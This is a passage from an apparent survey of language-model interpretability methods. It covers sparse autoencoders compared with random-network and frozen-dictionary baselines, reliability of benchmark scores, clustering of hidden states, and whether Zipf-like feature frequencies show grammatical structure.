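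A poor dictionary explains why the SAEs recover so little overall, and their fixed encoder seems to account for part of the additional loss on new combinations. Sparse coding also failed to learn a good dictionary at large sizes, and its correlation with the true concepts fell to about 0.3 at a size of 10,000. But it did about equally badly on familiar and new combinations, while the SAEs did worse on the new ones. In a more detailed comparison in the same paper, replacing the encoder helped most on new combinations.

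This matters for grammar because a feature for "subject" has to work with nouns that rarely appear as subjects. If an SAE learned "subject" mostly from nouns for people and animals, its feature could depend on those meanings and miss an unusual subject like "soup". The artificial experiment shows how this could happen, but it doesn't show that SAEs trained on language models fail this way.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 (2B) on eight text-classification tasks. In Gemma, classifiers averaged 95.8% with sparse coding, 94.6% with a top-k SAE and 95.6% with the original states. Sparse coding beat the SAE on every task, but the tasks tested only familiar combinations of concepts. No public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so the researchers could not check whether the failure on new combinations also occurs in real models.

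## Whether sparse features beat random baselines

With artificial data, researchers can compare an SAE's features with the concepts that generated the data. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers score its features indirectly. They check how well a feature's description predicts where it is active, how well the feature detects a named concept, and whether editing it changes the output as intended. A high score for a feature described as "plural nouns" shows that the model learned to represent plural nouns only if features that involve no learning score badly, and often they don't.

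The language model learns from text, and the SAE then learns a dictionary from the model's hidden states. Randomising the model's weights tests whether a score depends on what the model learned. Randomising the dictionary while keeping the trained model tests whether the score depends on which directions the SAE learned.

### Random directions

The simplest comparison, which doesn't need an SAE, is to pick a random direction in a trained model's hidden states, collect the sentences that score highest along it, and ask people to look for a pattern. When Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with BERT in 2021, annotators saw patterns about as often for random directions as for individual coordinates of the hidden states, and far less often in random sets of sentences.

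The toy language from the previous section shows how this can happen. Its state for "dogs" is [2, 1], and by the same rules "dog" is [2, 0], "chase" is [−2, 0] and "chased" is [−2, −1]. Along the arbitrary direction [0.6, 0.8], these four words score 2.0, 1.2, −1.2 and −2.0. The plural noun scores highest, so an annotator would label the direction "plural nouns". Along [−0.6, 0.8], "chase" scores highest, and the label would be "present-tense verbs". The states fall into grammatical groups, and the highest-scoring states along almost any direction belong to one of them. The labels therefore reflect real structure in the states, but they don't show that either direction is special. The "plural nouns" label is also incomplete, because "dog" scores 1.2 along that direction, which an annotator would miss by looking only at the top examples.

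### Random networks

Large dictionaries have too many features for people to describe, so researchers use a language model to write the descriptions and another to test them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether such scores separate trained networks from random ones. They trained top-k SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

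- the trained model
- the model at the start of its training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained input vectors kept
- a control in which the weights are trained but every occurrence of a word gets a new random input vector.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in passages of text. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for the two versions. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores differ between trained and random one-layer transformers.

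A random network can produce describable features because its input is already sparse. Each token is one word out of tens of thousands, and in every version except the control a word always has the same input vector. If the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zeros that records which words are present, then multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The list z stays the same, and only the directions change, from D to WD. For example, if W turns [a, b] into [b, 2a], the vectors for "cats" and "dogs" go from [1, 0] and [3, 1] to [0, 2] and [1, 6]. An SAE can learn these new directions, and the descriptions "the word 'cats'" and "the word 'dogs'" will be accurate even though the network has learned nothing.

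A transformer's non-linear layers may not destroy the sparse structure of its input. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with ReLU units and found that, even when the inputs were random and unstructured, the outputs were easier to reconstruct from a few features than the inputs were. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve the sparsity of their input or add to it.

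Heap and colleagues still found one difference between trained and randomised models, in how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, which they measured using entropy. A feature that responds only to "dogs" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to "men", "women", "babies" and "people" has 2 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, so features in later layers were less tied to single words. In the randomised models, it was mostly lower and did not rise. The control had high entropy throughout, because without fixed word vectors no feature can follow a word. High entropy is therefore informative only alongside a good description score.

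The experiment covers one family of models, and an average over 100 features can hide a minority that only a trained model would have. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score doesn't show SAEs finding more in trained models than in random ones.

The random baseline that keeps the trained input vectors is the most relevant to grammar. Solinsky and Pakhomov found plural features in the input vectors of three models, and random layers could pass this information on. A plural feature in a late layer may therefore come entirely from the input vectors.

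### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted what the SAE could learn. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the feature directions are random and never change. The SAE learns only when each feature is active and how strongly.
- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine what activates each feature are random and never change. The SAE learns the thresholds and the feature directions.
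- Soft-frozen decoder: the feature directions start out random and can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting point.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 (2B), 500 million tokens of text and dictionaries of 73,728 features. The best baselines came close to the ordinary SAEs on three popular scores. On interpretability, which measures how accurately a language model predicts a feature's activity from its description, the baselines scored 0.87 and the SAEs 0.90. On using a single feature to detect a concept, such as a text's language or topic, the baselines scored 0.69 and the SAEs 0.72.

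To test causal editing, an experimenter copies feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the intended change succeeds and how well everything else is preserved. The baseline scored 0.73, slightly above the sparse features' 0.72.

Each of these pairs uses whichever baseline did best on that score. The full results for one type of SAE, with about 160 active features per token, show that no single baseline keeps up everywhere:

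| Dictionary | Variance explained | Detection, one feature | Detection, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder is good at detection but poor at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder is good at editing but poor at detection. Korznikov and colleagues also report significance tests for two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 (8B). On single-feature detection and editing, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons. The other 19 don't establish equality, because each variant had only three training runs. Some of the ties in editing are uninformative because, at the other two layers, all SAEs score close to 0.5. An edit that changes nothing also scores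 0.5, since it fails completely at one half of the task and succeeds completely at the other.

The decoder baselines also leave the encoder trainable. Interpretability and detection depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, shows this by shuffling the directions of a trained SAE among its features. Interpretability stayed at 0.79 and detection at 0.86, while editing fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A frozen decoder with a trained encoder can therefore do well on interpretability and detection without having learned any directions. The frozen encoder is the stricter test for these two scores, and it does worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7 on interpretability.

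The soft-frozen decoder can still move its directions substantially toward a concept. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in any direction at right angles to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a concept's true direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a feature has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given concept, but 0.6 may be enough for a successful edit. When they raised the minimum cosine to the starting point to 0.95, which caps the component at about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68. The scores therefore do not require accurate directions, though they may benefit from roughly correct ones.

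A larger dictionary helps the random versions too. If each random feature is active on half of all sentences, the chance that it is active on exactly the five plural sentences in a set of ten is 1 in 1,024, so about 72 of 73,728 features would do so by chance. Testing on new sentences rules out most of these matches, but not those from features whose random weights happen to favour a group of related states, as [0.6, 0.8] favoured plural nouns.

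### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true directions they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, built each artificial state from about 20 of them, and trained SAEs with 3,200 features on these states. They counted a direction as recovered if some feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

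When all the true features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them found 3 of the 3,200 feature directions, while the fourth design, the top-k SAE, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where the most common features occurred about once in 16 states and the rarest about once in 300,000, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k SAE recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

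The test on artificial states may be harder than the real problem. By the estimate from the previous section, recovering 20 active concepts out of 3,200 takes about 20 × ln(160) ≈ 100 dimensions, which is all the artificial states have. By the same estimate, a large language model has more than enough dimensions. But the top-k result shows that the task is possible, so the other designs failed for a different reason. The top-k SAE's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where the frozen baselines came about as close to it as to the other designs.

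If real SAEs behave the same way, a feature for something as common as plural nouns is more likely to be correct than one for a rare construction.

### Different seeds, different features

An SAE starts training from random weights, which would hardly matter if it discovered a fixed set of features in the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same states in the same order and changed only the random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the pairs' average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

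In Llama 3 (8B), two dictionaries with 131,000 features each had only 30% of them in common. In Pythia-160M, two dictionaries with 32,768 features each shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other runs.

Shared features were easier to describe on average, but some unshared ones also had good descriptions. A feature for adverbs of frequency, such as "often", appeared in both runs with a cosine similarity of 0.97. One run also had a feature for definite articles and similar words in legal and formal text, and its description scored 0.91. The other run had no equivalent, and its closest feature, with a cosine similarity of 0.27, responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

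One explanation is that a model has far more features than a dictionary can hold, so each run finds a different selection. If so, larger dictionaries should agree more, but they agreed less. This makes the explanation less attractive but doesn't refute it, because the additional features may be rare ones that are hard to learn.

Alternatively, the runs may recover the same information but divide it up differently, as two maps of a city can use grids at different angles. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues that supports this. Features that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features mostly responded to rare surface patterns, but together they occupied subspaces that reappeared across runs.

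### Auditing the scores

If random baselines do well on a score, either the features or the score may be poor. Chanin's May 2026 audit examined six scores from SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs. It scored the same SAE repeatedly to measure noise, followed the scores during training, and tested them on artificial data where the true features are known. For the last test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on states built from 16,384 features, some of which were special cases of others, and checked whether SAEs with more accurate directions got higher scores. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

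| Score | What it measures | Agreement with true features |
|---|---|---|
| Concept detection | Whether a few features can detect a concept | 0.48 to 0.87 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing a concept's features harms only the probe for that concept | −0.03 at the standard setting |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing features cures a probe of a misleading association | 0.65 at the standard setting, −0.64 when removing 500 features |
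| Interpretability | Whether a description predicts a feature's activity | Unknown |
| Causal editing | Whether an edit changes one fact and leaves others alone | Unknown |

The version of the detection score that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable score overall. Chanin recommends abandoning the two scores in the middle of the table. With 500 features removed, both fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Spurious correlation removal also ranked a dictionary made of true features below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

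The interpretability and causal editing scores had little noise, but Chanin couldn't check them against the truth, because artificial states come with no text to describe and no model to edit. The frozen baselines came closest to trained SAEs on these two scores and one other. A detection score can also be too easy to separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. A probe using 16 of an SAE's features detected single true features with over 99% accuracy for nearly all the SAEs, although the average cosine between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

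### What defenders of sparse features can answer

Some tests do separate learned features from random ones. Chanin tested an SAE with a random encoder and decoder. It scored 0.69 on interpretability and 0.29 on editing, compared with 0.79 and 0.70 for a trained SAE. This is a weaker baseline than the frozen ones, in which some parts are still trained, but the gaps show that training affects the scores.

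Tasks with a known answer separate SAE features from random baselines more clearly. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, who trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned to predict chess moves. The SAE features recovered the position of the pieces with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for a random transformer. Linear probes reached 0.98, so the SAEs missed some of the information in the states. Pieces still on their starting squares offer an easy shortcut that could inflate the score. At the first layer, the features scored 0.52, but this fell to 0.01 when the researchers ignored those pieces.

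A test by Makelov and colleagues, also in Shi and colleagues' survey, comes closer to testing grammar. GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something, and the experimenter tries to change its answer by editing a few features. A dictionary with a frozen decoder worked markedly less well for this than trained dictionaries.

Paulo and Belrose instead propose treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the states, without claiming that it lists the features the model "truly" uses. This is reasonable for someone who wants ideas about what a model might represent, because each idea can then be tested separately. But it means that one can no longer infer a unit inside the model from an interpretable feature. The dictionary's usefulness also has to be shown, and in a comparison by Wu and colleagues that the survey covers, SAEs were not competitive with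 simpler methods for detecting concepts or steering a model's output.

Better training might remove some of the problems. Longer training increased the agreement between seeds, and SAEs with a sparsity penalty in the loss agreed more than top-k SAEs. However, agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because two runs can produce the same mistake. Agreement can also come from a shared starting point. Shi and colleagues cite Brzozowski and Chung's 2026 finding that one supposedly stable design gave every run the same initial dictionary and had no advantage when the starting points were independent.

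Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of the evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs. That is fair for their experiments on Gemma. Their artificial test is harder to treat as only a critique of the evaluations, because three SAE designs learned the wrong features in it.

### What this means for a grammar feature

Suppose an SAE feature described as "plural nouns" has an interpretability score of 0.9. The score shows that the description fits the feature. It does not show that the transformer's layers learned anything about grammatical number, because that information can come from the trained input vectors. It also does not show that the model has a single unit for plural nouns, because a largely random dictionary can also contain such a feature. A feature that responds to only one word, such as "the", is even weaker evidence, even if it is labeled "determiner", because a random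 network would probably have it too.

Effects on the model's grammar are better evidence. In Solinsky and Pakhomov's experiments, removing a plural feature weakened Pythia's preference for plural verbs after plural nouns. A random network has no such preference, so it could not produce this result. The shared features that Brinkmann and colleagues found across languages are also hard to explain without training, because there is no reason to expect French and English plurals to activate the same feature in a network with random weights.

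Both results support the claim that the model learned something about grammatical number. They are weaker evidence that the model divides number up as the dictionary does. Another seed might produce five or twelve plural features for Pythia instead of eight, with different boundaries. Before concluding that Pythia has separate plurals for separate fields of meaning, one would want to see the same division in several training runs and to repeat the edits with the best features of a frozen-decoder SAE. If those edits changed the verb just as much, the finding would be about number in the hidden states, and the eight features would be one of many ways to describe it.

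## Clusters of hidden states and word-like frequencies

Clustering is a simpler alternative to an SAE. It puts each hidden state into one group with others that lie near it. Like an SAE, it needs no grammatical labels, so it could find categories that linguists never thought to look for. Some researchers also treat clusters or features as a vocabulary and test whether a few are very common and most are rare, as with words. Clusters and word-like frequencies are both easy to find, even in data with no grammar.

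### The standard clustering method

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, set out a procedure that later studies have largely kept:

1. Collect word vectors. They ran 250,000 random news sentences, about five million words, through BERT-base. They dropped closed-class words such as articles and prepositions, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times, which left about 210,000 vectors per layer.
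2. Put every vector in a cluster of its own.
3. Merge the two clusters whose union adds the least variation within clusters. This is *Ward's criterion*. If clusters A and B have n_A and n_B members and means m_A and m_B, merging them adds (n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B)) × ‖m_A − m_B‖².
4. Repeat until K clusters remain. They used K = 1,000.
5. Compare the clusters with known labels. A cluster matches a label, such as "plural noun", if at least 90% of its words have that label.

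Suppose the states are the numbers 0, 1, 9 and 10. Merging 0 with 1 increases the total squared distance between states and their cluster means by (1 × 1 / 2) × 1² = 0.5, and so does merging 9 with 10. Merging the two pairs would then increase it by (2 × 2 / 4) × 9² = 81, so it makes sense to stop at two clusters. The jump is rarely this clear with real states.

Dalvi and colleagues chose 1,000 clusters because using fewer gave many clusters of over 1,000 words, and using more gave many with fewer than five different words. They also tried two standard methods for choosing the number, but neither gave reliable results. The elbow method is meant to find the point after which extra clusters hardly reduce the variation within clusters, and the silhouette score measures whether items are closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other one.

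### How many clusters matched

These are the matches among the 1,000 clusters from BERT's last layer, for seven of the ten kinds of label:

| Kind of label | Matching clusters |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 297 |
| Capitalisation | 229 |
| Semantic tags, such as "person" | 96 |
| Supertags, which encode how a word combines with its neighbours | 87 |
| Phrase chunks | 63 |
| WordNet categories | 39 |
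| First word of a sentence | 35 |

When Dalvi and colleagues merged the part-of-speech tags into nine coarse ones, the share of clusters matching a tag rose from 30% to 50%. They take this to show that BERT has learned coarser categories than the annotators used. But merging tags can never lower the share, because a cluster that is 90% singular nouns is also at least 90% nouns, and with a single tag every cluster would match.

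Another weakness is that the labels for parts of speech, semantic tags, supertags and chunks came from BERT-based classifiers, which Dalvi and colleagues had trained on annotated text. Since the clusters also came from BERT, a mistake that BERT makes about a whole group of words can count as a match.

The clusters grouped words differently at different depths. Clusters of the input vectors mostly contained words with the same letter sequences. Matches with parts of speech, supertags and chunks were rare in the lower layers and most common in the middle and higher ones. Matches with WordNet categories were most common in the lowest layers and declined after the middle ones. Clusters of sentence-initial words appeared only in the last layers. RoBERTa and another transformer, XLNet, broadly followed the same progression, though in XLNet matches with grammatical categories became much less common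 at the end.

Three annotators also examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer. They judged 243 of them (87%) meaningful and created 174 labels. Of these, 152 were semantic, such as names of ice-hockey teams, and only one was syntactic ("first word"). Hardly any clusters concerned relations between words, which is a likely result because the method handles words one at a time.

### Purity from word identity alone

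A cluster can match a grammatical label perfectly for the wrong reason. If it contains 500 occurrences of "the" and nothing else, all its members are determiners, but the states need only identify the word to produce it. Published methods exclude this case. Dalvi and colleagues discarded closed-class words and kept at most ten occurrences of each remaining word, so an average cluster of 210 words contains at least 21 different ones. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, count only clusters with more than five different words. Word identity can still improve a cluster's match with a label to a lesser extent, since most words nearly always have the same part of speech.

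*Purity* is the share of items that have the most common label in their cluster. Take 100 words of text, made up of 40 occurrences of "the", 20 of "dogs" and 40 of "love", of which 24 are verbs and 16 are nouns. Grouping them by word gives a baseline, which one can compare with three clusters of hidden states:

| Group | Determiners | Nouns | Verbs | Correct under the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
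| By word: "the" | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| By word: "dogs" | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| By word: "love" | 0 | 16 | 24 | 24 |
| Cluster 1 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Cluster 2 | 0 | 34 | 2 | 34 |
| Cluster 3 | 0 | 2 | 22 | 22 |

The clusters have a purity of 96%, but grouping by word identity alone gives 84%, so only the remaining 12 points are evidence that context affected the states. The difference is clearer for the word "love" alone, where the baseline is right 60% of the time and the clusters 90%. The baseline must have the same number of groups as the clustering, because purity rises with the number of groups and reaches 100% when every item has its own.

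In Dalvi and colleagues' own results, clusters of the input vectors rarely matched parts of speech, which suggests that processing in the later layers made a difference. But the input vectors clustered by spelling, so this partial baseline may be a poor estimate of how well word identity alone could predict parts of speech. A better baseline would assign each word its most common part-of-speech tag, or cluster context-free vectors that group words by use.

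Even a large lead over the baseline doesn't require a syntax tree, because the previous word is often enough to tell the noun "love" from the verb, as in "the love" and "they love".

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, explain why grammatical groups should form in a model trained only to predict the next word. They represent the training text as a table with a row for each word, a column for each context, and a 1 wherever the word follows that context. In a simplified model of training, the word vectors come to reflect the main patterns in this table after subtracting each column's average. If "dogs" and "cats" both follow "the" and "big" but never "they will", while "sleep" and "bark" follow "they will" but never "the" or "big", the two nouns have identical rows, as do the two verbs, so each pair ends up together. The table records which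 words can come next, which is real grammatical information, but a noun cluster doesn't require a representation of phrases or roles.

### What a failed match means

Clustering can also miss properties that the states contain, because it groups them by whatever dominates the distances. Suppose that one entry of a state encodes the topic and another encodes number:

- "dog" is [10, −1] and "dogs" is [10, 1]
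- "poem" is [−10, −1] and "poems" is [−10, 1].

Merging "dog" with "dogs" increases the within-cluster sum of squares by 2, while merging "dogs" with "poems" increases it by 200. With K = 2, each cluster contains one singular and one plural, so neither matches a number label. A linear probe can still classify number perfectly using the second entry of each vector.

Durrani and colleagues grouped the states into 600 clusters and counted a cluster as matching a label if at least 95% of its words had that label. In ordinary BERT, at most 23% of the clusters in any layer matched a part of speech. After further training on part-of-speech tagging, the figure reached about 84%. When the further training was instead on judging whether film reviews are positive, the figure fell below 5% in the final layers. Training on a task therefore reorganises the states around that task's labels. The sentiment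 model may still represent parts of speech, but they may account for less of the distance between its states.

### Whether there are clusters at all

Ward's method produces K clusters from any data with at least K points. For example, with K = 2 it splits the evenly spaced numbers 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10 into the lower two and the upper two, which reduces the total within-cluster variation by 80%, from 55.6 to 11.1. A large reduction is therefore not evidence of clusters.

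The *gap statistic*, which Robert Tibshirani, Guenther Walther and Trevor Hastie proposed in 2001, compares the reduction with what unclustered data would give. Let W_K be the within-cluster variation with K clusters. The statistic is

Gap(K) = average of log W_K over random reference data − log W_K for the real data.

The reference data usually consists of many random samples spread uniformly over the range of the real data. In this example, the four evenly spread numbers stand in for them, and the real data is 0, 1, 9 and 10:

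| K | W_K, real | W_K, reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 55.6 | −0.39 |
| 2 | 1 | 11.1 | 2.41 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 2.41 |

The rule picks the smallest K whose gap is at least as large as the gap for K + 1, allowing for random variation in the reference samples. Here it picks K = 2. When it picks K = 1, the data gives no evidence of clusters.

Whether hidden states appear clustered depends heavily on the reference they are compared with. States vary much more in some directions than in others, so a long, thin cloud without any gaps can look clustered when compared with points spread uniformly in a box. Random points with the same mean as the states and the same variation in each direction make a stricter reference. Hidden states may pass even this test only because occurrences of the same word lie close together, so the comparison with word identity is still necessary.

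A second test measures stability by clustering two overlapping random samples of the text and checking whether the words they share fall into the same groups. Suppose the first sample gives {a, b} and {c, d}, and the second gives {a, b, c} and {d}. Of the six possible pairs, three agree, because a and b are together both times while d is apart from a and from b both times. This 50% agreement is what chance would give for clusters of these sizes, so the *adjusted Rand index*, which corrects for chance, is 0. An index of 1 would mean identical clusterings. Rerunning Ward's method on the same data doesn't test stability, because the method involves no randomness.

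Stability across samples doesn't establish that clusters exist. If the states form one long cloud, clustering any sample into two groups will split it near the middle, and the two halves will be quite stable. Instability is more informative because it means the boundaries depend on which sentences the researcher used.

Dalvi and colleagues had a related problem assigning new words to their clusters. Picking the nearest cluster centre was inaccurate because the clusters had irregular shapes. A trained classifier did better, with a precision of 75% on held-out data. They raised precision further by keeping only assignments with a classifier confidence of at least 97%.

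Durrani and colleagues tested the sensitivity to K more directly by repeating their BERT experiments with values from 200 to 1,000, and they report that the patterns didn't change. This supports the trends across layers, but it doesn't support any particular set of 600 categories.

### From clusters to learned codes

Newer work mainly uses clusters to explain individual predictions. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) clusters the hidden states of the training text with the 2022 method, using 400 or 600 clusters. For a new sentence, it identifies the words that contribute most to the prediction, and a classifier assigns each word's state to a cluster. A language model then describes what the cluster has in common with the sentence. Removing the most relevant cluster's contribution from a state changed the prediction in up to 46% of cases. This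 test goes beyond label matching because it measures an effect on the model's output.

Hierarchical clustering compares every pair of states, so its memory use grows with the square of their number. *Vector quantisation* avoids this. It assigns each state to the nearest of K vectors, or codes, which are trained so that a decoder can rebuild the states from them. Each state gets one code, whereas an SAE represents a state as a sum of several features. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) needed 2.5 gigabytes of memory for 500,000 states, while hierarchical clustering needed 229 gigabytes for 200,000 and failed on larger sets. In most of their tests, removing a code's direction also changed the model's confidence at least as much as removing a cluster's direction. They note that K affects how fine-grained the concepts are, and the researcher still has to choose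 it.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds the states of a higher layer from the codes of a lower one. Its experiments on RoBERTa show that the data may do little to determine the codebook size, K. The effective number of codes in use, which equals K if all the codes are equally common, was 30 for a codebook of 50, 139 for 400 and 185 for 1,200.

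The same paper has a good test for context. In a model trained to classify film reviews, an average of 69% of the words assigned to a code came from reviews with the same verdict, compared with 50% for random assignment. That baseline is too low, because words like "terrible" come mostly from negative reviews whatever the model does. But Garg and colleagues also found that about 76% of content words got different codes in positive and negative reviews, which word identity can't explain. For example, "entertainment" got a code that was 91% negative in one review and a code that was 97% positive in another. The same design would work for grammar, by comparing the codes for noun and verb uses of a word like "love".

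### Zipf's law in feature frequencies

In a long text, the r-th most common word occurs about 1/r times as often as the most common one, a pattern called *Zipf's law*. If the most common word occurs 60,000 times, the 1,000th most common should occur about 60 times.

The frequencies of SAE features roughly follow Zipf's law. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the features in publicly released SAEs by how often each was active. A Zipf curve accounted for 98.2% of the variation, and for 99.6% among features ranked 100 to 20,000. It fit the rarer features beyond rank 20,000 much less well.

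The curve has the form 1/(r + β)^α, which is more flexible than the simple law. For states of the same size as GPT-2 small's, Ayonrinde found α ≈ 1.0 and β ≈ 6.8. With these values, the most common feature is only 8.8/7.8 ≈ 1.13 times as common as the second, while the simple law predicts that it is twice as common. The 100th most common feature is 1.94 times as common as the 200th, which is close to the simple law's prediction. Feature frequencies therefore resemble word frequencies in the long tail, but not among the most common features.

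*Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found approximately Zipfian feature frequencies in SAEs trained on retrieval models, which turn texts into vectors for search. The paper then used the features in place of words in BM25, a classical formula for ranking search results that gives rare terms more weight. In a collection of 1,000 documents, for example, a term that occurs in 10 of them gets a weight of log(990.5/10.5) ≈ 4.5, and one that occurs in 500 gets zero. Searching with features matched or beat the models' usual method, which compares one vector per text.

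The result shows that the features carry information about a text's topic. But BM25 doesn't need terms to have roles, because it adds up their separate contributions and ignores how they relate. Clavié and colleagues also describe a 2026 system by Han and colleagues that applies BM25 to SAE features of images, so a vocabulary that works for search can come from non-language data.

### Why the law is weak evidence

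George Miller pointed out in 1957 that random typing produces something close to Zipf's law, and Wentian Li analysed the case in more detail in 1992. Imagine someone hitting 26 letter keys and a space bar at random, all with the same probability. Each extra letter makes a particular word 27 times rarer, because one more keystroke has to come out right. It also makes 26 times as many words possible. So as the rank grows by a factor of about 26, frequency falls by a factor of 27, which gives

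frequency ∝ 1/r^(log 27 / log 26) ≈ 1/r^1.01.

Random typing produces word frequencies that follow Zipf's law almost exactly, even though the text has no grammar or meaning. It isn't a realistic account of language, and its frequencies fall in steps because all words of the same length are equally common. A detailed comparison could distinguish it from language, but an approximate fit to Zipf's law can't.

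Random typing is an example of a more general mechanism. Words of one length all have the same frequency, and the law appears only because length varies. In 2016 Laurence Aitchison, Nicola Corradi and Peter Latham argued that hidden variables of this sort produce Zipf's law in many kinds of data. Suppose that features belong to four levels of generality, that each level accounts for a quarter of all activations, and that features within a level are equally common:

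| Features in the level | Ranks | Share of activations per feature | Share × last rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2–11 | 0.025 | 0.275 |
| 100 | 12–111 | 0.0025 | 0.278 |
| 1,000 | 112–1,111 | 0.00025 | 0.278 |

Under Zipf's law, frequency times rank is constant, and in this example the product is nearly constant at the end of each level. Nothing in the example is specific to language. It only requires some features to be much more general than others.

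SAE features could follow Zipf's law for an even simpler reason, which is that words already follow it. An SAE with one feature for each common word would reproduce those words' frequencies, and an SAE can learn such features even from a transformer with random weights.

The training method can also impose Zipf's law. Ayonrinde treats the underused features at the end of the curve as a defect and adds a term to the training loss that makes them more active. One of the paper's SAE designs fixes in advance how many tokens activate each feature, according to a Zipf curve. Ayonrinde also describes a version in which every feature gets the same number of tokens, which would remove the Zipf pattern without changing the language model.

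### Which tests should follow

A cluster of nouns suggests a category, which can be tested by holding out every occurrence of some nouns, forming the clusters without them, and checking whether the held-out nouns join the noun cluster more often than their context-free vectors would predict. Words such as "love" are the most useful for this test because the same word can be a noun or a verb. If the proposed category is a role, such as the one who chases, the test can use the four-sentence families from Dawlah and colleagues' probing study, in which cats and dogs take turns chasing each other in active and passive sentences. States that cluster by role would group "cats" from the two sentences where the cats chase with "dogs" from the two where the dogs chase. If the states cluster by animal instead, role may still be present in a less prominent direction, which a probe can look for. In either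 case, an intervention is needed to show that the model relies on the category.

A Zipf curve suggests only that some features are far more general than others. Running the same SAE design on a random-weight transformer can show whether the curve depends on training. Evidence about grammar requires a measure that depends on order, such as how well the current cluster or feature predicts the next one. Shuffling the words before they enter the model should weaken that prediction, even though the word counts stay the same. But a code that merely identified each word would also pass this test, because the words in the original text are already ordered. The clusters would therefore have to predict their successors better than the same number of groups based on word identity.

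## Whether the model uses the structure that a test finds

A cluster, feature or probe can pass every control described so far and still concern a property that the model doesn't use to make its predictions. The invented case of a perfect parse that every later layer multiplies by zero is extreme, but trained networks also contain information that their task doesn't require. To find out whether a model uses a structure, researchers change the hidden states and see what happens to the output.

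### Properties that the task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, they trained one network on the roughly 70,000 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense can't help a network choose an answer on these pairs because it never varies. They trained a second network on an equally large sample of the full collection, where tense varies, and then probed both networks for the tense of new sentences.

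One design scored 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs only and 82.9% after training on the mixed pairs (chance is 50%). The same experiment with singular subjects and singular objects gave similar results, and scores from the two training sets never differed by more than three points.

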